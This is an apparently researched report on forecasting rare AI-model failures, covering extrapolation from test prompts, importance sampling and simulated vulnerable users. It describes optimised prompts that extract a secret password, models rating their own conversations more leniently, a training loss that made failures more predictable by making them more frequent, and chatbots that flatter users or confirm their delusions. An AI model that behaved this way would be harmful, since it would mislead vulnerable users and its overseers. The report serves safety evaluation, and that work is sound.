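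The curvature term appears when the tail isn't straight. If very high scores become rare faster than the line implies, the term adds to the forecast's overestimate. If they become rare more slowly, it reduces the overestimate and may turn it into an underestimate.

The most dangerous term is the occupancy term, which appears when a separate group of much worse prompts is missing from the test but present in later use. In one experiment, such a group made up about 0.15% of the tasks. A test of 100 tasks would miss the group 86% of the time, while 2,000 later tasks would include at least one task from it 95% of the time. If the test misses the group, the line describes the ordinary prompts accurately but doesn't account for the bad ones.

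Schwarzer and Niekum illustrate this with a language model that was given a secret password and told never to reveal it. Most of the prompts were ordinary attempts to get the password, but a few contained text that a search program had optimised to extract it. For one password, judging by the scores, the line put the worst prompt's chance of success at about 35%, when it was actually 93%.

No adjustment to the line solves this problem. Schwarzer and Niekum show that a missing group stays hidden even if the developer uses more points, assumes another shape for the tail or corrects the forecast by its past average error. The developer needs to test more prompts or deliberately search for unusual ones.

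They also checked the method on first messages from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, using a small Qwen model. They measured properties such as the length and toxicity of a reply, and extrapolated from 5,000 messages to 50,000. The forecasts were too high for length and toxicity, apparently because these measures have an upper limit that the smaller sample did not come close to. The forecasts were too low for the total improbability of a reply. These properties are not failures, but the results suggest that a single correction is unlikely to work everywhere.

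Even if the line is exactly right, the worst of n prompts will exceed the forecast score about 63% of the time, because each prompt has a 1/n chance of exceeding it. A developer who needs a safety margin should use the forecast for several times as many prompts as it expects. With the forecast for three times as many, the chance that the worst prompt exceeds it falls to about 28%, again assuming the line is right.

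### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the line fits better. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly split a pool of tasks at random into a small test set and a large deployment set. They fit the line to the test set, measure its squared errors on the worst tasks in the deployment set, and adjust the model's weights to reduce those errors. They call this measure of error the forecastability loss.

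Used alone, this loss can make a model more predictable by making it fail more often, and the researchers found that it frequently did. In an illustrative run, the forecast and the actual worst case moved close together after training, but the worst prompt now had a 98% chance of extracting the password. The researchers therefore block any adjustment that would make the model riskier on a task, and add a penalty for drifting from its original behaviour.

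With these restrictions, the squared error of the forecast for the worst prompt fell by a factor of about 60 in a model with 0.6 billion weights. Ordinary training against password leaks reduced the error by a factor of less than 20, even with the forecast corrected afterwards. Both kinds of training made leaks far less likely, but ordinary training changed the model's behaviour on unrelated conversations over a hundred times as much. In a second experiment, where a small program had to navigate a grid without stepping on traps, the new training did no better than ordinary training until the researchers also corrected the forecasts.

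The experiments were small and used artificial groups of bad cases, and the improvement was smaller in a trial with an 8-billion-parameter model. A developer who knows about a dangerous kind of prompt could use the method to make failures on it less common and easier to forecast. But the method works only if the training pool contains examples of that kind of prompt, so it can't reveal kinds that are missing from the pool.

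An easier precaution is to test the line on the prompts already available. The developer can fit it to 1,000 of them, forecast the worst of the next 50,000, and compare the forecast with the actual result. If the forecast is far too low, the developer has reason to distrust the longer extrapolation. A good match is weaker evidence, because a group of prompts that makes up one in a million would probably be missing from all 51,000.

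### Importance sampling

For the average rate, the difficulty is to estimate very small elicitation probabilities without drawing a huge number of answers. Importance sampling does this by drawing answers from a version of the model that fails more often, then weighting each answer to undo the change:

estimated probability = sum of (original model's probability of the answer ÷ altered model's probability of it) over the failing answers ÷ number of answers drawn

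Suppose the original model fails on a prompt 1 time in 10,000. Then 500 of its answers have a 95% chance of containing no failures. If an altered version fails 1 time in 10, 500 of its answers contain about 50 failures. Each failure gets a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.1 = 0.001, so the estimated failure rate of the original model is 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton began this line of work on language models in 2024 with a much narrower problem. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as estimating the chance that a model would produce one particular rare fragment of text as the prompt varied. Wu and Hilton drew the prompts from artificial distributions, and importance sampling gave the best estimates among the methods they compared.

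Angell and colleagues apply the technique to whole answers. They make the altered version by calculating a vector for harmfulness, much as one calculates a persona vector, and adding it to the activations while the model writes. Adding too much produces answers the original model would almost never give, which are of little use for learning how the original fails. They therefore blend the two models' probabilities for each fragment. They can also let the altered model write only the beginning of an answer and have the original finish it. The fragments after the switch have the same probability under both procedures, so they don't affect the weight.

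Angell and colleagues chose the strength of the change, the blend and the switching point on a tenth of the requests, and used the same settings for all of them. With 1,000 answers per request, their estimates for most requests were close to those from 10,000 ordinary answers. They report needing 10 to 20 times fewer answers overall, and estimating probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 answers. They found similar reductions for sycophancy and invented facts.

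That comparison can't show how accurate the method is for much rarer failures. If a model fails once in a million answers, 10,000 ordinary answers will nearly always contain no failure, so there is no reliable figure to compare the estimate with.

### Unstable weights

Importance sampling gives the right estimate on average, but a single run's estimate can be badly wrong if the altered model fails in different ways from the original. Suppose a model falsely claims to have run a search in 10 of every 100,000 answers to a prompt. In one of the 10 it invents a news website, and in the other nine it says "I checked". The altered model invents a website in 10% of its answers but says "I checked" in only 1 of 100,000.

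A developer who draws 500 answers from the altered model will see about 50 invented websites, each with a weight of 0.0001, and probably no answer containing "I checked". The estimate is then 1 per 100,000, which is ten times too low. In about one run in 200, an "I checked" answer will appear with a weight of 9, and the estimate will jump to about 1,800 per 100,000. In the usual run, the developer would have no warning of the error, because the 50 failures all have similar weights and the estimate looks precise.

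Longer answers make this worse, because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its fragments. If the original model gives each fragment a probability 1% higher than the altered model does, an answer with 500 fragments has a weight of about 145. The developer can keep every weight at or below 2 by drawing half of the complete answers from the original model and calculating the weights for the combined sample. This prevents the huge overestimates, but the sample will still usually miss any kind of failure that is rare in both models.

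Dorman and colleagues estimate how often TinyStories-8M, a tiny model trained on children's stories, writes a story that is unusually hard to read. They sample from a series of altered distributions, each favouring hard-to-read stories a little more than the last. To generate a sample, they cut an existing story at some point, have the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the change according to a rule that favours hard-to-read stories. Repeating this produces many unusual stories, and a weighting formula combines the samples from all the distributions into one estimate. Neighbouring distributions overlap, so the estimate doesn't depend on one large jump between typical and rare stories.

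Each new story depends on the one before, so the team discarded the first tenth of every run, along with runs that hadn't stabilized. Its results for one prompt required about a billion fragments of text. The researchers estimate that Google's Gemini models process that much in about a second, so a large developer could run the procedure for a few important prompts but hardly for millions.

### Following the failure rate from one model to another

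Logit path extrapolation avoids weights. It also uses a less safe version of the model, but mixes the two models' scores for each possible next fragment. The developer starts with mixtures that fail often, counts the failures, and increases the original model's share. In experiments, the logarithm of the failure rate fell roughly in a straight line as that share rose, so the developer can extend the line to estimate the original model's failure rate.

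For example, suppose a model fails in 40% of answers when the original model's share is 0.5, in 8% at 0.6 and in 1.6% at 0.7. Each increase of 0.1 divides the failure rate by five. Extending that pattern to a share of 1, which is the original model alone, gives a forecast of about 13 failures per 100,000 answers, based on a few hundred answers.

The main test used Alibaba's Qwen 3 4B and a version altered to remove its tendency to refuse. The prompts were harmful requests that Qwen had refused 100 times out of 100, and the task was to identify which ones it would answer at least once in 100,000 tries. Logit path extrapolation matched ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer sampled responses, and it did better than importance sampling.

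The figure of 30 measures how well the method sorts prompts into two groups, so it isn't directly comparable with the 10 to 20 that Angell and colleagues report. A method could sort prompts well and still overestimate every rate several times over. The straight line is also only an observed pattern, and it may bend if the original model fails in a way that the altered one rarely does.

### From one prompt to all traffic

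To forecast failures from a prompt's elicitation probability, a developer also needs to know how often users send prompts like it. If the estimate of their share of traffic is off by a factor of ten, the forecast will be too, however precisely the developer measured the elicitation probability.

Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording of a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. One prompt, however carefully measured, therefore does not reliably represent all the ways people might ask the same thing. They report that the probabilities for a set of requests can predict the average and worst-case probabilities for new ones, again with extreme value theory. Past conversations of the kind used in deployment simulation would be a better source of prompts for this than a list of harmful requests.

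Most of those conversations will be irrelevant to any given failure, so the developer may want to choose prompts selectively. If a classifier marks 1% of traffic as risky, the developer can take half of the test prompts from that 1%. Each risky prompt gets a weight of 0.01 ÷ 0.5, or 0.02, and each of the others 0.99 ÷ 0.5, or 1.98, which restores both groups to their true shares of traffic. OpenAI's LASER tool (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively) combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find the most valuable data for safety evaluation. With any selection tool, the developer can calculate a failure rate from the chosen prompts only if it records each prompt's chance of selection.

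None of these methods removes the grader's errors. In importance sampling, good answers can carry large weights, so one false flag can dominate the estimate. Human reviewers should therefore check the flagged answers with the largest weights before anyone relies on the estimate.

Importance sampling also requires access to the exact probability of every fragment under both models, and the alterations described here require access to the weights or activations. A developer has all of this for its own model, but an outside tester who can only send messages usually has to sample ordinary answers and count the failures.

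Elicitation probabilities measured on past prompts are almost no help in predicting failures that depend on a new ability. Jones and colleagues note that attackers may also adapt their prompts to the new model. They suggest continuing the measurements after release, so that the developer can refit the line to current prompts and estimate how much longer the model can run before the risk becomes too high.

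## Users whose circumstances bring out the failure

An elicitation probability is the chance that a particular prompt will produce a failure. The prompts that are likely to do so may come mostly from a small group of people, so a failure can be rare across all conversations and still be common for people in certain circumstances. A model that flatters users will do little harm to someone who wants feedback on a birthday poem, but it could do a great deal of harm to someone who has barely slept for a week and is about to put their savings into an invention.

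To calculate the overall rate, the developer divides conversations into groups and adds up what each group contributes:

overall rate = sum over all groups of (the group's share of conversations × its failure rate)

In an invented example, people in a mental-health crisis account for 0.5% of conversations. The model fails in 8% of those conversations and 0.02% of the rest.

| Group | Conversations, out of 100,000 | Failure rate | Failures |
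|---|---|---|---|
| People in crisis | 500 | 8% | 40 |
| Everyone else | 99,500 | 0.02% | 20 |
| Total | 100,000 | 0.06% | 60 |

Two thirds of the failures come from 0.5% of conversations, so the forecast depends heavily on that share. If the share is really 0.2%, these conversations contribute 16 failures and the total falls to 36.

A random test of 1,000 conversations would include about five from people in crisis and would have a 55% chance of containing no failures. Testing only typical users could make a rise in the failure rate look like a fall. If an update halves the failure rate for everyone else but doubles it for people in crisis, the overall rate rises from 60 to 90 failures per 100,000 conversations.

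### Simulated users with psychiatric vulnerabilities

*Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIM-VAIL, a test of how chatbots respond to such users. The preprint came out in February 2026, and Nature Medicine published a revised version in August. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users, and Anthropic's Petri tool ran the conversations.

Each simulated user had one of five vulnerabilities and one of six aims. The aims were to have a belief confirmed, get approval for a risky action, be reassured and avoid a difficulty, form an exclusive bond with the chatbot, play down symptoms, and have an extreme state admired. This gave 30 simulated users, who each talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges.

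The simulated users were told to steer the conversation towards their aim without revealing it. The published supplement, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), includes the instructions. For example, a user with psychosis who wants a bond with the chatbot trusts almost nobody else and seeks a secret alliance with it. The instructions also forbade users to ask for methods of self-harm, violence or crime, so any harm had to come from how the chatbot responded to a message that seemed permissible.

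Judge models gave more than 90,000 ratings, from 1 to 10, on 13 aspects of mental-health risk. The main measure was a general score for concerning behaviour. The table shows how Weilnhammer and colleagues think supportive replies could worsen each vulnerability, and compares the scores.

| Vulnerability | How a supportive reply could do harm | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis (here, seeing threats and hidden meanings in ordinary events) | The chatbot agrees that the neighbours are watching, and the user shares more elaborate suspicions | Highest |
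| Mania (very high mood and energy, with little sleep) | The chatbot cheers on a plan, and the user does more and sleeps less | Highest |
| Depression | The chatbot calls withdrawal understandable, and the user withdraws further | Intermediate |
| Insecure attachment (a strong fear of abandonment) | The chatbot promises closeness, and the user relies on it more | Intermediate |
| Obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) | The chatbot says that nothing is contaminated, and the relief brings the user back for more reassurance | Lowest |

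The user's aim could change this order. Chatbots generally replied safely to users with OCD, but less often when those users wanted a bond with the chatbot or help with a risky plan. Chatbots did particularly badly with depressed users who romanticised their suffering, manic users who played down their symptoms, and users with psychosis who wanted a bond.

Among the chatbots, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest scores for concerning behaviour and Grok 4 the highest. Newer models generally did better than older ones, except for the two Grok models, whose scores rose sharply with manic users. GPT-4o did worse with psychosis and mania than with OCD, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst with users who wanted a bond or admiration. An average over all users would hide these differences. The newest of the nine models dates from September 2025, so later models may not have the same weaknesses.

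At least 518 of the 810 conversations contained a reply that scored 7 or more, but only two of those were among the 90 conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, Sonnet 4.5 also scored the individual replies, including its own. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, the researchers report that models rated their own conversations 0.9 points lower on average than other models did. For Sonnet 4.5 the gap was only 0.2 points, so leniency towards itself probably explains little of its good result.

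The design is better for finding weaknesses than for measuring failure rates, because each chatbot was tested in only three conversations with each profile. Even if a chatbot passed all three, its failure rate with that profile could be as high as 63%.

### What the doctors' ratings can establish

A reviewer objected that the first version relied entirely on simulated conversations and automated scores. Weilnhammer and colleagues then asked 27 doctors, mostly in the UK, to rate 375 exchanges without knowing which chatbot had replied. In about 80% of their ratings, the doctors scored the realism of the user's message at 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, where 4 meant "broadly plausible".

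A message can be plausible without being typical. The doctors saw one message and one reply at a time, so they couldn't judge whether a real person would keep pursuing the same aim for ten messages. The researchers acknowledge that their profiles leave out much of the variation in how people of different ages, cultures and levels of education describe their troubles. They also tested the models without the consumer apps' safeguards, instructions and memory.

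On safety, the doctors' ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.49, compared with 0.41 between two doctors who rated the same exchange. The judge therefore seems to rank replies about as well as one doctor does. But the team had first subtracted each rater's average, which removes differences in strictness. A strict doctor and a lenient one could rank the replies identically and still count very different numbers of failures, so the correlation gives little support for any particular failure rate.

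A psychiatrist on the team, who scored a third of the conversations in full, agreed with the judge more closely, at 0.73 on a measure where 1 is perfect. But he had helped choose the aspects of risk that the judge scored, so he was likely to read them the same way.

### How a user and a model reinforce each other

Scores for concerning behaviour tended to rise as the simulated conversations went on, fastest in those involving mania or psychosis. Some conversations stayed safe throughout, some got worse gradually, some went wrong soon after the first exchange and stayed that way, and in others the chatbot recovered.

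Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation in *Technological folie à deux*, named after a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. People tend to prefer information that supports what they already believe, and training on human ratings can make a chatbot inclined to agree. When it agrees, the user becomes more certain and says so. The chatbot's next reply is based on the whole conversation, including that message, so it adapts to the user's growing certainty.

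Some users are probably more susceptible than others. Dohnány and colleagues note that people with psychosis may form confident beliefs on little evidence. People with psychiatric diagnoses are also more likely to be lonely, so they may talk to a chatbot for longer and have fewer friends who would question an odd idea.

A hypothetical example shows how this can raise a failure rate. Suppose a model agrees with a delusional claim in 2% of its replies until it has agreed once, and in 30% of its replies after that. In a conversation with ten replies, it would agree 0.44 times on average, a rate of 4.4% per reply. The rate measured on first replies alone would be 2%. The extra failures all occur in the 18% of conversations where the model agrees at least once.

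Dohnány and colleagues tested the idea in 300 simulated conversations about a worrying incident at work. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played users with different levels of paranoia, and another played chatbots with personalities ranging from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other, but the researchers acknowledge that this is weak evidence about people. They had also instructed some of the chatbots to be paranoid.

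Weilnhammer and colleagues later ran a stronger test, after a reviewer pointed out that rising scores alone don't prove a loop. The chatbot might get worse with any distressed user, whatever that user says. In each conversation except the two with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the team found the first reply that scored 7 or more. In one experiment, they rewrote the user's message before that reply to be calmer and had the chatbot answer both versions. It answered the calmer version more safely, so its behaviour depended on what the user had just said.

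In the other experiment, the researchers replaced the chatbot's bad reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue. On a scale from 1 to 10, the chatbot's next reply scored 0.68 points lower than in a matching conversation that kept the bad reply. The difference was still 0.42 points at the fifth reply. One better reply therefore led to a small improvement that lasted for several replies.

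This second experiment doesn't prove that the effect came through changes in the user's behavior. The chatbot also reads its own earlier replies, so it may have continued in the tone of the safer one. The simulated users pressed only about 0.1 points less after the safer reply, and the researchers call that analysis exploratory. A real person might calm down more, since the simulated users were still instructed to pursue their aims.

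### Disempowerment in real conversations with Claude

Anthropic's study of 1.5 million Claude conversations avoids the problem of simulated users. Sharma and colleagues took conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 and looked for what they call disempowerment, in which a person ends up with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that don't reflect their own values. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

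The researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript rarely shows what someone believed or did afterwards. They also counted conversations with signs that disempowerment had actually occurred, for example when a user acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message that Claude had written.

| What the conversation showed | Per 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|
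| Signs that the user was severely vulnerable | about 330 |
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 76 |
| Signs that a distorted belief had taken hold | 48 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 18 |

The last two figures are probably too low, because many people who are harmed never return to the conversation to say so. Severe vulnerability measures exposure and doesn't imply that Claude did anything wrong. The second row is closest to a failure rate, since a severe rating means Claude confirmed a delusional belief or gave the user fabricated information.

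About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some form of disempowerment, compared with about 5% on health and under 1% on software development. Software made up roughly 40% of all conversations, which lowered the overall rate.

Sharma and colleagues also rated four circumstances that might make disempowerment more likely: vulnerability, emotional attachment to Claude, dependence on it, and treating it as an authority. The more severe the circumstance, the more often the conversation had disempowerment potential, with few exceptions. Signs of actual disempowerment also became more common, most strongly with attachment and with treating Claude as an authority. However, the same model rated both the circumstances and the disempowerment potential from the same transcript. If it rated replies to distressed people more harshly, the association would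 look stronger than it is.

The conversations with potential to distort beliefs resembled the proposed loop. Claude agreed too readily more often than it invented something. Users typically sought its agreement and built on it, and the problem grew during most of these conversations. When people asked for moral verdicts or for messages to send, the problem more often stayed at the same level.

Opus 4.5's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since it counts confusing "moderate" with "severe" as agreement. Severe cases are so rare that rating even a small share of moderate ones too high could noticeably inflate the severe rate. The first screening step also missed about 10% of the conversations with moderate or severe signs.

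User approval is a poor warning signal here, because users were more likely than usual to give a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential. Regret may not reveal the problem either, because most users who had acted on a distorted belief still held it, although those who had sent messages written by Claude were often sorry. Between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate and severe cases became more common among the conversations that users rated. The researchers can't say whether this happened because the models changed, the users changed, or users chose different conversations to rate.

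The first screening step also removed conversations in which the user had malicious intent. People who deliberately provoke failures need a separate estimate in any case, because repeated attempts raise their chance of success.

### From a stress test to an overall rate

The University of Oxford, where some of the SIM-VAIL researchers work, warns that the results don't show how often concerning conversations occur in ordinary use. A developer might still be tempted to estimate this by multiplying the simulated failure rate by the share of real conversations that involve vulnerable users. At least 64% of the simulated conversations contained a reply scoring 7 or more, and about 1 in 300 real Claude conversations involved a severely vulnerable user, which would give about 213 failures per 100,000 conversations.

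That figure has little meaning. The 64% is an average over nine chatbots, and using the result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone would give about 7 per 100,000. The average also weights all 30 profiles equally, although some must be far more common than others. Anthropic's 1 in 300 includes people in many kinds of distress, most of whom presumably don't spend ten messages trying to get a chatbot to endorse a delusion.

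To get a usable figure, the developer needs to know what share of its own traffic comes from each group. Published estimates of how many people use chatbots for emotional support or companionship range from 2% to 24%, according to Dohnány and colleagues, so a forecast that relied on them could be off by a factor of 12. Medical statistics count people instead of conversations. If people with a condition use chatbots more than average, their share of conversations will be higher than their share of the population.

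Classifying a sample of past conversations is usually better, as OpenAI did for its figures on sensitive conversations. But a classifier for a rare group has the same problem with false flags as a grader for a rare failure. If people in crisis account for 0.2% of conversations, and the classifier finds all of them but wrongly flags 0.3% of the rest, it will flag about 0.5% of conversations, and 60% of those flags will be wrong. Using 0.5% as the group's share, with the 8% failure rate measured on genuine crises, gives the inflated total of 60 failures per 100,000 conversations from the first example, when the true total is 36.

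The developer can avoid this error by measuring the failure rate on the flagged conversations. Only 200 of every 500 flagged conversations involve a crisis, so about 16 of the 500 will contain a failure, a rate of 3.2%. Multiplying this rate by the 0.5% of conversations that are flagged gives the correct contribution of 16 per 100,000. This works even if the classifier is inaccurate, as long as the developer uses the same flags for both percentages and also tests a sample of unflagged conversations.

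The developer could replay 500 flagged conversations with the new model. If 16 contained a failure, the 95% interval for the group's failure rate would run from about 2% to 5%, so the group would account for between 10 and 25 failures per 100,000 conversations overall. A random sample would need about 100,000 conversations to include 500 from this group.

An ordinary replay produces only one new reply, so it would miss most of the build-up. A reasonable compromise might be to start from a real flagged conversation and let a simulated user continue it, without instructing that user to push for a bad answer. OpenAI's early experiments with longer simulations brought no clear improvement, but they measured ordinary traffic, where loops of this kind may be too rare to affect the average.

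### When empathy counts as a failure

A grader that checks for excessive agreement may also mark down replies that a good therapist would give, as one of the journal's reviewers said of SIM-VAIL. Therapists who treat psychosis acknowledge the person's feelings and often present unusual experiences as common, because constant worry about a relapse can make one more likely. The reviewer said that a reply becomes a problem when it endorses the belief as well as the feeling.

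"That sounds frightening" acknowledges a user's fear of being watched, while "You're right, they are watching you" confirms the belief. A grader that flags both will overestimate the failure rate, and a developer who trains against those flags may end up with a model that responds coldly. Reassurance is even harder to judge. Telling someone once that a door handle is clean is ordinary kindness, but telling them for the twentieth time may sustain a compulsion. The reviewer added that most people without training would also keep reassuring the person, and asked whether a chatbot should be expected to do better.

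Weilnhammer and colleagues accepted much of this. The revised paper separates clear failures, such as helping someone harm themselves, from behaviour that depends on context and repetition. They argue that a chatbot used by millions at all hours should meet a higher standard than an untrained person. They found that rewording the judge's instructions hardly changed its scores, but consistent scores can still rest on a wrong definition of harm.

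For a forecast, it seems best to count clear failures separately from those that depend on context. Reassurance needs a definition that covers the whole conversation, such as "The model answered the same request for certainty at least three times without suggesting another way to cope". Clinicians should help decide when reassurance counts as a failure, and the developer should check how often they agree.

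### Privacy

To estimate exposure, a developer has to look for signs of illness or distress in people's private conversations. A forecast needs only totals, so the developer doesn't have to know which users are vulnerable. Sharma and colleagues used a tool called Clio, in which models classify the conversations and summarize large clusters of them, and they say that nobody viewed user data without permission. Because of these privacy protections, they could study only single conversations and couldn't see whether a user recovered or got worse.

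Using the same classifier to protect people during a conversation would be more intrusive, because it means classifying each user as vulnerable or not. In 60% of the conversations the hypothetical classifier flagged, the user wouldn't be in crisis. These errors cancel out in the forecast, but during a conversation they could lead to guarded replies or an unwanted suggestion to seek help.

Researchers could instead ask volunteers to share their conversations and report on their health later. The follow-up reports would cover what happened after the conversations ended, which transcripts can't. But people who are paranoid or ashamed may be the least likely to volunteer, so the results would be more useful for learning how failures develop than for estimating how common these users are.

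## Harm that recurs across a user's sessions

Someone who uses a chatbot every day can encounter the same failure repeatedly. One reply that wrongly calls a lump harmless may do little damage, but twenty such replies over a month could keep a person from seeing a doctor. The same failure rate per reply can arise whether failures are spread across many users or concentrated among a few, so a forecast of this kind of harm also has to estimate how failures are distributed across users.

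### The same rate in two different months

Suppose that a model fails in 10 of every 100,000 replies and that each user receives 200 replies a month. If every reply carries the same independent risk, the chance that a user meets at least one failure in the month is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^200 ≈ 2.0%

and nearly everyone in that 2% meets exactly one. Now suppose that all the failures fall on 1% of users, for whom the model fails in 1% of replies. These users can expect two failures a month each, and about 87% of them will meet at least one. That is 0.87% of all users, with 2.3 failures each on average. With a million users, both months contain about 20,000 failures.

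| Failures a user meets in the month | Users, if failures are independent | Users, if all failures fall on 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 980,198 | 991,340 |
| One | 19,606 | 2,707 |
| Two | 195 | 2,720 |
| Three or more | 1 | 3,233 |

Fewer people encounter a failure in the second month, but more than 3,000 of them encounter at least three. For a failure such as confirming a delusion, those are probably the people to worry about.

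### Measuring the concentration

To tell whether a month's failures are spread across users or concentrated among a few, the developer needs to count each user's replies and the failures among them. If failures were rare and independent, the failure counts would follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. In the concentrated month, the variance is about three times the mean. People use chatbots in very different amounts, so the developer should calculate each user's expected count from that user's own number of replies. Otherwise heavy users will seem more prone to failures when they have only received more replies.

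Even a fairly small sample can reveal strong concentration. Among 5,000 users with 200 replies each, we would expect about one user to have two or more failures if failures were independent, and about 30 in the concentrated case. Grading errors can distort this comparison in either direction. Random false flags are spread across users and hide the concentration, while a grader that repeatedly mistakes one novelist's fiction for harm creates a false cluster. People should therefore check the flagged replies of the users with the most flags.

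A beta-binomial model describes the spread in more detail. It assumes that each user has a personal failure probability, drawn from a beta distribution, which is a flexible family of curves for values between 0 and 1. Fitting the model to the counts gives two parameters, a and b:

average failure probability = a ÷ (a + b)

within-user correlation = 1 ÷ (a + b + 1)

The within-user correlation is 0 if replies to the same user fail independently and 1 if a user's replies either all fail or all succeed. In the concentrated month it is about 0.0099. A beta-binomial model with a = 0.01 and b = 100 has the same average failure rate and correlation, but it spreads the risk more gradually across users, and the difference between the two grows with time.

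| How the risk is spread | Users who have met a failure after one month | After one year |
|---|---|---|
| Equally over all users | 2.0% | 21% |
| Beta-binomial | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| Entirely on a fixed 1% of users | 0.87% | 1.0% |

These figures assume that nobody's risk changes during the year. The last two rows are hard to tell apart after one month, so a developer with only a month of data should be wary of predicting how many people will ever encounter the failure.

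Concentration also widens the margin of error for the ordinary rate per reply. For a sample with m replies from each user, the variance grows by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × within-user correlation

For the concentrated month, clustering increases the variance by a factor of 1 + 199 × 0.0099, or about 3.0. Suppose a developer grades a million replies from 5,000 users and finds 100 failures. If the replies were independent, the 95% interval would run from 8.0 to 12.0 failures per 100,000 replies. Clustering widens the margin by a factor of the square root of 3.0, so the interval should run from 6.6 to 13.4. The million replies give about as much precision as 340,000 independent ones.

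The developer can avoid this loss by taking one reply from each of a million users, and a random draw from a very large product's traffic comes close to that. But the developer can't tell from such a sample whether any user met the failure twice. The developer could sensibly use single replies to estimate the overall failure rate, and the complete histories of a smaller random group of users to estimate how concentrated the failures are among users.

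### Why a failure comes back to the same person

Harm may recur because the model has a stable habit. If it gets the calories in rice wrong, someone who cooks rice every day will see the error every day. The user may also have a lasting concern, such as a fear of illness, that leads to risky questions in session after session. The product can carry a pattern forward too, because many chatbots save notes about the user and give them to the model at the start of later conversations. Patterns can also carry forward within a long conversation, because the model reads everything it has already written. Finally, a user who finds that a certain wording gets a more agreeable answer will probably use it again.

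Developers can separate these causes by rerunning a user's recent prompts with that user's saved memory, with no memory, and with another user's memory. They must keep the model version and all other instructions the same, and collect several answers to each prompt.

| Cause | With the user's memory removed or swapped | A further check |
|---|---|---|
| Habit of the model | The failure continues | It also appears in other users' ordinary prompts |
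| Need of the user | The failure continues | It appears mainly in prompts that express the need, from the first session on |
| Saved memory | The failure becomes rarer | It becomes more common for a second user who receives this user's memory |
| Adaptation by the user | The failure continues | With memory off, the user's early prompts produce it less often than the later ones |

The causes can also combine. A person who fears illness may persuade the model that a lump is harmless, and the memory system may then save that belief as a fact about the user. Swapping real people's notes would expose private information, so the developer should use invented histories or those of volunteers.

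### Saved memory and agreement

Saved notes can make a model repeat a user's mistake in a later conversation, as Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues found in *Recalling Too Well* (2026). They took 598 questions about science, medicine and morals, and for each one had a model play a user who held a mistaken belief while another model played the assistant. They then put the question to a model that had seen nothing, the full conversation, or only the notes that one of three commercial memory systems had made from it. Their measure of sycophancy was how often the model chose the user's mistaken answer on questions it had answered correctly without any history. The results for GPT-5.2 were:

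| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| The full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

The notes did more damage than the whole conversation because they tended to include the user's claims and omit the assistant's objections. In a further test on the moral questions, Mem0's notes produced sycophancy 43.7% of the time when the assistant had supported the user's belief and 42.1% when it had criticised it. The figure fell to 6.9% when the user had accepted the criticism. The notes were just as influential when the user was right, moving the model to the correct answer on 72 to 87% of the moral questions it had first got wrong. Having the memory system include the assistant's side of the conversation or summarise the history reduced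 the sycophancy.

Every conversation in that experiment concerned a mistake that mattered to the later question, but most of what people tell a chatbot has no bearing on what they ask later. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used real histories instead. In that study, 38 US students used a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 queries each. The team then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

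Without any history, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave sycophantic replies 30% of the time. Adding a profile that summarised the student's conversations raised this by 45 percentage points, while adding the full conversation history raised it by 12. Unrelated synthetic conversations of the same length raised it by 9, so much of the history's effect may have come from its length alone. Claude Sonnet 4's rate also rose more with the profile (33 points) than with the history (2 points). But GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either, and Llama 4 Scout became more sycophantic with the history but not with the profile, so a developer can't assume that a new model will behave like an older one.

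The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the information about the user. A test that removes both at once can't separate their effects. The developer could add a condition that keeps the instruction but leaves the profile empty.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher failure rates, with the median of 18 models failing 97% of the tests for sycophancy caused by memory. A search program found combinations of notes and questions that made models fail, so the figure doesn't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. The benchmark's set of 100 questions for which the notes are helpful is more useful to a developer, because a model that ignored every note would do badly on them and so couldn't pass as safe overall. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) similarly tests whether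 a model ignores, limits, updates or uses a memory when it should.

To turn such results into a forecast, the developer has to estimate how often a harmful note is relevant to a later question. Suppose that 2% of users have notes containing a false belief, and that the belief matters in 1 of every 500 replies to them. If the notes raise the failure rate in those replies from 5.7% to 41.2%, they add about 71 failures per 100,000 replies for these users but only 1.4 per 100,000 across all traffic. A developer who watched only the overall rate might miss the increase for these users.

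### Long conversations

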